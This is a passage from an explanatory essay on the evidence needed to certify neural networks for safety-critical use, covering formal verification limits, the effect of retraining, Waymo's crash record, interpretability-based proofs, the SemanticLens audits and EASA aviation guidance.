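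The number of parameters doesn't determine how hard a query is. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its queries allow only one pixel to change. The percentages for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers would probably be higher on randomly chosen photographs, because these tests exclude the easiest queries.

The results on the transformers show how far the tools are from handling current AI. These transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of pictures correctly. Steerling-8B has about 100,000 times as many parameters. Although the queries allow each pixel value to change by only one brightness level, the winning tool left more than a third of the queries unsolved.

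Researchers are making the tools faster. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes a way to discard parts of the input range during the search. Kaulen and colleagues report that this cut the running time by more than half on some control problems. Davis and colleagues (2026) found that two leading tools consistently became faster when they looked ahead before choosing a split. Speedups of this size help with queries that the tools were slightly too slow to finish, but a few dozen more undecided units in a network can cancel them out.

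A greater limitation is that many of the properties cover very little. One set of queries tests whether a network still recognises an object in a room after the camera moves by a tiny amount, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. The winning tool solved 99% of these queries, but its proofs don't cover a camera that has been bumped a centimetre out of place.

Some researchers specify broader properties by attaching an image generator to the network being tested. The generator draws a car at a chosen distance, and four other inputs vary the surroundings. A solver can then check whether the network estimates the distance correctly over a range of scenes, instead of over tiny changes to one photograph. The proof covers only pictures the generator can draw, so someone still has to show that these resemble real camera images.

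The verification tools can also be wrong. One test in the competition contained 50 false properties with hard-to-find counterexamples. One tool reported 12 of them as proved, and another reported 18. The winning tool found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had designed the test. The organisers also found inputs that broke a property on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. A proof about the network's mathematical formula may therefore not hold exactly for the network running on the vehicle's chip.

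NASA researchers met similar limits with conventional software. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only if designers build the system with it in mind. Engineers can do that with a 300-unit network for five measurements, but they have much less freedom to do so when the task requires a large network trained on camera images.

### A retrained network needs new evidence

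Even strong evidence applies only to the version of the network that was tested. Marko and colleagues explain that manufacturers have to keep changing automated vehicles after sale to handle new traffic signs and rules, fix errors and close security holes. They warn that a change can disturb functions already proved safe, so the vehicle may need to be certified again.

When engineers change conventional software, they can use records that link code to requirements to limit how much they retest. If they change a landing alarm, they can see which other parts depend on it and concentrate their tests there. Retraining a network can change millions of weights at once, including weights that affect its behavior in situations the developers didn't intend to alter. A proof about the old weights doesn't apply to the new ones.

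Developers can easily rerun stored test cases after retraining a network, but the overall score may stay the same even if the network makes new mistakes. Suppose the old network was wrong on 100 of 10,000 cases. Retraining might correct 60 errors on parked cars and introduce 60 on pedestrians, leaving accuracy at 99%.

When developers repair a network, the count of failure-free trials from actual use starts again. Butler and Finelli point out that each repair to any program creates a new program, and that only testing the final version without further changes measures it directly. Developers who find a dangerous fault will normally, and rightly, repair it, but they then lose much of their evidence, so the version in use is often the one with the shortest record.

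### What Waymo's record can prove

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has one of the best safety records available for a system that relies on neural networks. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo compares its crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers on similar streets, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

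| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The difference in injuries is too large to be due to chance. Waymo's rate corresponds to about 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers, and a count of 180 would vary randomly by only about 15% either way. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on only about three Waymo crashes, so its size is less certain.

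The comparison also depends on how Waymo estimates the human rate. Drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are missing from the records. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. It is harder to decide which human drivers to compare with. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the average includes old cars and distracted drivers. Critics therefore say that Waymo's record may be due mostly to automatic emergency braking.

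An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found a similar result over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower (ConsumerAffairs, *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*). The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute's researchers judged for themselves which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, but they relied on mileage that Waymo supplied.

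There is much less evidence about the worst outcomes. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo has not yet driven enough to analyse fatal crashes separately. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and about 40,000 people die on the roads, or roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive about 225 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than this average. If there were one death, it would need about 355 million.

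Waymo added about 50 million miles to its total between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, 225 million miles would take more than a year, and the company won't leave its software unchanged for that long. Its total mileage combines years of driving by successive versions, so it is reasonable evidence of how well the company develops and checks its software, but weaker evidence about the latest version.

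Waymo's track record is convincing partly because human drivers crash so often. At an average of 20 miles an hour, its mileage represents about 14 million hours of driving. Even if the cars had never failed, we could conclude only, by the 3/n rule, that they fail less than once in about 4.5 million hours. Showing that they fail less than once in a billion hours would take more than 200 times as much driving without a failure.

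Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways, so the 82% figure doesn't measure how its cars compare with human drivers there.

An injury rate also leaves out dangerous mistakes that happen to hurt nobody. If a car drives into a construction site without injuring anyone, the rate doesn't count it, though the same mistake could kill a worker on another night. Infobae reports a related criticism from Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, that combined safety figures can make unusual situations and minor incidents seem less important.

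The statistics are also weaker when cars share software, because the 3/n rule assumes independent trials and these cars' trips are not fully independent. Unlike human drivers, who have different habits and make different mistakes, the cars may all make the same mistake. A fleet could drive millions of miles without encountering a particular kind of road closure, then fail repeatedly on the first night it encounters one.

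Waymo could collect this record only by putting its cars on public roads, so regulators did not have it when they first had to decide whether to allow the cars there. The company describes the figures as retrospective and says it uses a separate safety case to judge whether its software is ready.

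## How far do readable internals help with validation?

Readable internals might supply some evidence before a system goes into use, unlike a driving record such as Waymo's. For example, OpenAI's researchers used the bracket circuit to predict that their model would fail on long lists, then confirmed that it did. But validation also needs evidence that a network works, and one group has tried to get this by turning an explanation of a network into a mathematical proof.

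### From an explanation to a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models are right on 99.92% of inputs on average. This figure is exact because a computer can try all 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Trying every input proves how accurate a model is, but it soon becomes impossible as the inputs get longer. With 20 numbers instead of four, there would be about 10^36 inputs.

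The researchers therefore examined one of the models and found that its single attention head pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. If the input is 50, 49, 30 and 10, the 50 receives 1/(1 + 1/3.4), or about 77%, of the attention, the 49 receives about 23%, and the other two receive almost none. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since removing the part of the attention that depends on position left the models' average accuracy almost unchanged. The same description fitted all 151 models.

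Each proof is a calculation on a model's weights that gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proofs, which use different amounts of the explanation. Three of them show the pattern.

1. The first uses no explanation and runs the model on every input.
2. The second uses the finding that order hardly matters. It replaces each input with simpler ones that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For 12, 50, 30 and 41, it checks combinations of 50 and 41 with either 12 or 30. If the model would answer 50 every time, even with the numbers in the least favourable order, the original input counts as correct. There are at most 64^3, or 262,144, sets of three numbers to consider.
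3. The third also uses the finding that attention rises steadily with size, which makes most of those combinations unnecessary.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Fuller use of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about 4 million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is 16 times shorter than the second, but its guarantee is much weaker. The models are equally accurate in all three rows. The guarantee drops because the explanation is only approximately true of the models, and the shorter proofs rely on it more. Across the 102 versions, shorter proofs used more of the explanation, and there was some evidence that proofs based on explanations closer to the model's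 real workings gave better guarantees for their length.

Ordinary ablation tests an explanation by setting the unexplained parts of a network to average values. This method instead assumes the values that would reduce accuracy most, so a wrong explanation leads to a low guaranteed accuracy but never to a false guarantee. The circuit that Drori's pruning found for a nonsense task could not have passed this test, because the guaranteed accuracy can't exceed that of the complete model.

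The proofs also cover more than most proofs in the verification competition, which concern small changes to one input. A guarantee of 95.3% applies to all 16.8 million inputs together. But it is an average that treats every input as equally likely, and it doesn't show which inputs the model fails on.

### Why unexplained noise weakens the proofs

The main obstacle is the part of a network that seems to follow no pattern. Suppose the input is 50, 49, 49 and 49. The 50 receives 53% of the attention and the three 49s receive 47% between them. Copying a number raises its score about 21.7 points above the others, so the lead of 50 over 49 is

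21.7 × (0.53 − 0.47) ≈ 1.3

The last number in the input also affects the scores directly, without passing through the attention head. These effects are about 2.5 points in size and contribute almost nothing to the models' accuracy. But a proof that uses only their size has to allow for the possibility that they favour 49, which would reverse the answer. Looking up each effect would show whether they do, but it would make the proof longer.

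Gross and colleagues found that such details can determine whether a proof gives a useful guarantee. One version that simplified the direct effects still guaranteed an accuracy of 63.3%. When they bounded the leftover error using only a measure of its overall size, the guarantee fell to about 0.0003%.

The problem gets worse as networks grow. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points and 100 unexplained parts can each move the lead up or down by 0.1. If these errors are independent, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 1, so the network is nearly always right. But a proof has to cover the worst case, where they add up to 10, so it fails. Later layers can also amplify errors from earlier ones.

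Later work has extended the method to other small networks. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied one-layer transformers that add numbers as on a clock face. They found that each neuron in the MLP contributes something like the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and used this to analyse the layer without checking every input. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation let them guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from earlier published explanations of such networks, so the method also exposed gaps in researchers' understanding. All of these networks are much smaller and simpler than even a small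 language model.

### Finding components that use the wrong cue

For larger networks, researchers can ask the easier question of whether the network relies on the right kind of evidence. Dreyer and colleagues built SemanticLens to answer it for image networks with thousands of neurons. A SemanticLens audit has four steps.

1. For each neuron, the software collects the images that activate it most (30 were enough in the ImageNet experiments) and crops them to the relevant part.
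2. CLIP, a model that gives matching pictures and captions similar lists of numbers, converts each crop into such a list. The average of these lists represents the neuron's meaning.
3. The auditor writes down the cues that the network should use and the ones it should not. CLIP converts these into lists as well, and the software measures how similar each neuron is to each cue.
4. Another method estimates how much each neuron contributed to particular predictions.

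One of the paper's examples is a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Dermatologists check moles with the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution over time). A neuron with a similarity of 0.8 to "irregular border" and 0.1 to "ruler" would be valid, one with 0.1 and 0.7 would be spurious, and one with 0.1 for both would be unexpected. If the spurious neuron contributes strongly to melanoma predictions, the developers can look at the training photographs that activate it. They might discover that doctors had mostly placed rulers beside moles that already looked suspicious. Test photographs from the same clinics would probably contain the same pattern, so the network's test score would not reveal the problem.

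The "unexpected" group is an improvement on probes, which can find only the concepts someone thought to look for. But the sorting depends on CLIP, which may not recognise a subtle medical texture. It also uses only the images that activate a neuron most, so the neuron's weaker responses could go unnoticed. A person still has to decide which cues are valid, although Dreyer and colleagues describe the method as working without human input. A single photograph also can't show how a mole has changed, so a network with only valid neurons could still be unable to apply the last part of the ABCDE rule.

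### What reading cannot establish

A reader can only compare a network with their own idea of what it should do. Doctors recognised the asthma graph as wrong only because they knew how hospitals treated these patients. If nobody remembers that some pedestrians use wheelchairs, a reviewer may find a clear set of neurons for people walking and approve them. The specification is then at fault, but the reviewer is reassured because the network's readable internals match it.

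Reading part of a network also gives no assurance about the rest, and much remains unexplained even in the bracket circuit and Steerling-8B. Explaining 90% of a network doesn't remove 90% of the risk, because the remaining 10% may handle the rare situations in which failures are most dangerous.

Reading a network can help find rare failures that random testing would probably miss, but it can't show how often they will occur in use. Suppose a network fails on one input in 10,000. A thousand random tests have only about a 10% chance of including even one failure. Someone who has read the network and suspects that it fails on long lists can check with a few tests. Those tests don't give the failure rate, because they don't measure how often long lists occur in use. Reading also can't reveal how dirty a camera lens will get or whether staff will ignore an alarm, so engineers have to measure these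 in the field.

### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 that sets out how much of a network it expects people to understand before the network is used in aircraft. The paper is guidance for companies seeking approval and is not yet binding law. How much a system must explain to its operator depends mainly on how much authority the system has.

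| Level | Who decides and acts | Example | Explanation for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person | Display that detects nearby aircraft | Nothing beyond existing rules |
| 1B | The person, with suggestions from the system | Choice of diversion route | Enough to judge the suggestion |
| 2A | The system performs set tasks under full oversight | Configuring the aircraft for landing | Feedback on its decisions and actions |
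| 2B | Both share tasks flexibly, under the person's oversight | Virtual co-pilot | Enough to agree on a plan |
| 3A | The system, unless the person overrides it | One person managing several drones | Enough to know when to override |
| 3B | The system alone | Fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no operator |

EASA uses learning assurance in place of tracing code to requirements. Applicants must show that their data represent the conditions of use, and that the trained model is robust and performs well enough on new data. The aim is to open the black box "as much as practicable".

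Developers, certification authorities and accident investigators need more detailed explanations than pilots do, and EASA expects to require them at every level. These explanations should clarify how inputs lead to outputs, and help to detect bias and rule out unintended behaviour. EASA's example methods include heat maps and collections of the inputs that most activate a unit, both of which are post-hoc. An applicant could produce some kinds of heat map without learning much about the network. EASA expects its list of methods to change as research progresses.

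The system must also check that its inputs stay within the range it was designed for, estimate its confidence, and record enough data for investigators to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. EASA does not ask for the activations in between. Investigators with an exact copy of the network could recalculate them from the inputs, but would still need a way to read them.

EASA asks that explanations for operators be clear, relevant, valid and well timed. If a system can lower the landing gear, for example, it should tell the crew before doing so, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft performs. In an emergency, an explanation may have to be very short or wait until afterwards, since reading it takes attention away from flying.

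EASA accepts that applicants may not always be able to explain a network's inner workings well enough. They may then have to reduce the remaining risk in other ways, for example by adding a conventional program that blocks any command outside safe limits. EASA has responded to the shortage of evidence mainly by keeping networks out of the most critical functions, rather than by requiring them to be readable. Aviation grades components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. For now, EASA will accept networks trained on labelled data only at C or below, and those trained without labels only at D.

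Formal rules are still being developed. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act. It contains general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes the aim that systems be "both technically reliable and operationally understandable". A crew could find a system understandable in this sense even if nobody could follow its weights.

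EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply these standards to particular areas of aviation. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), as of 10 September EASA had not yet published it or responded to the comments on the first. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft update of the concept paper that adds Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

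SAE International and EUROCAE are also writing a joint industry standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, they accept that people can't directly understand a complex model's design or trace it to the functions it serves. They therefore rely on controlling the development process and measuring performance, and write that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds". The draft covers only models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before use, again at level C or below. They had hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

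Neither EASA's guidance nor the draft standard requires readable internals. In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. It added that a software tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Companies don't have to wait for the final rules, because EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. A developer could therefore get an ordinary network approved by using good data, thorough tests, monitoring and post-hoc explanations, if its function is not too critical.

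### Is careful testing enough?

Some researchers think regulators should care even less about explanation. The philosopher Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that medicine often relies on treatments nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Doctors use these drugs because experience and trials show that the drugs help.

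A convincing explanation can also be dangerous. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Irregular beats were known to predict death, so suppressing them seemed likely to save lives. Two of the drugs did suppress them, but it took a trial to reveal that patients on those drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

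Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a similar case in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. A heat map may highlight the right part of a chest x-ray without showing which feature there affected the network's output, and doctors tend to assume it was the one they would have looked for. They recommend rigorous validation, including on data from other hospitals, and warn against making explanations a condition for clinical use. The apartment experiments support this doubt, since people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting its largest error. But the objection is mainly to explanations of single decisions, and it applies less to reading a whole model before anyone uses it.

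The main reply is that tests measure how often a model fails under the test conditions, but can't show why it will fail next. The pneumonia model's asthma rule would have improved its score on further tests with patients from the same hospitals. A trial in which the model decided whom to send home could have exposed the error, but only by putting people with asthma at risk.

The comparison with drugs also has limits, because an aspirin tablet contains the same molecule as the one in the trial, whereas developers retrain networks and hospitals replace their scanners. If an audit finds that a cancer detector responds to a faint pattern produced by one brand of scanner, a hospital about to change brands knows what to test before it relies on the detector again, even if the earlier trial found no errors. The hospital still has to run the test, because the audit's finding may be wrong.
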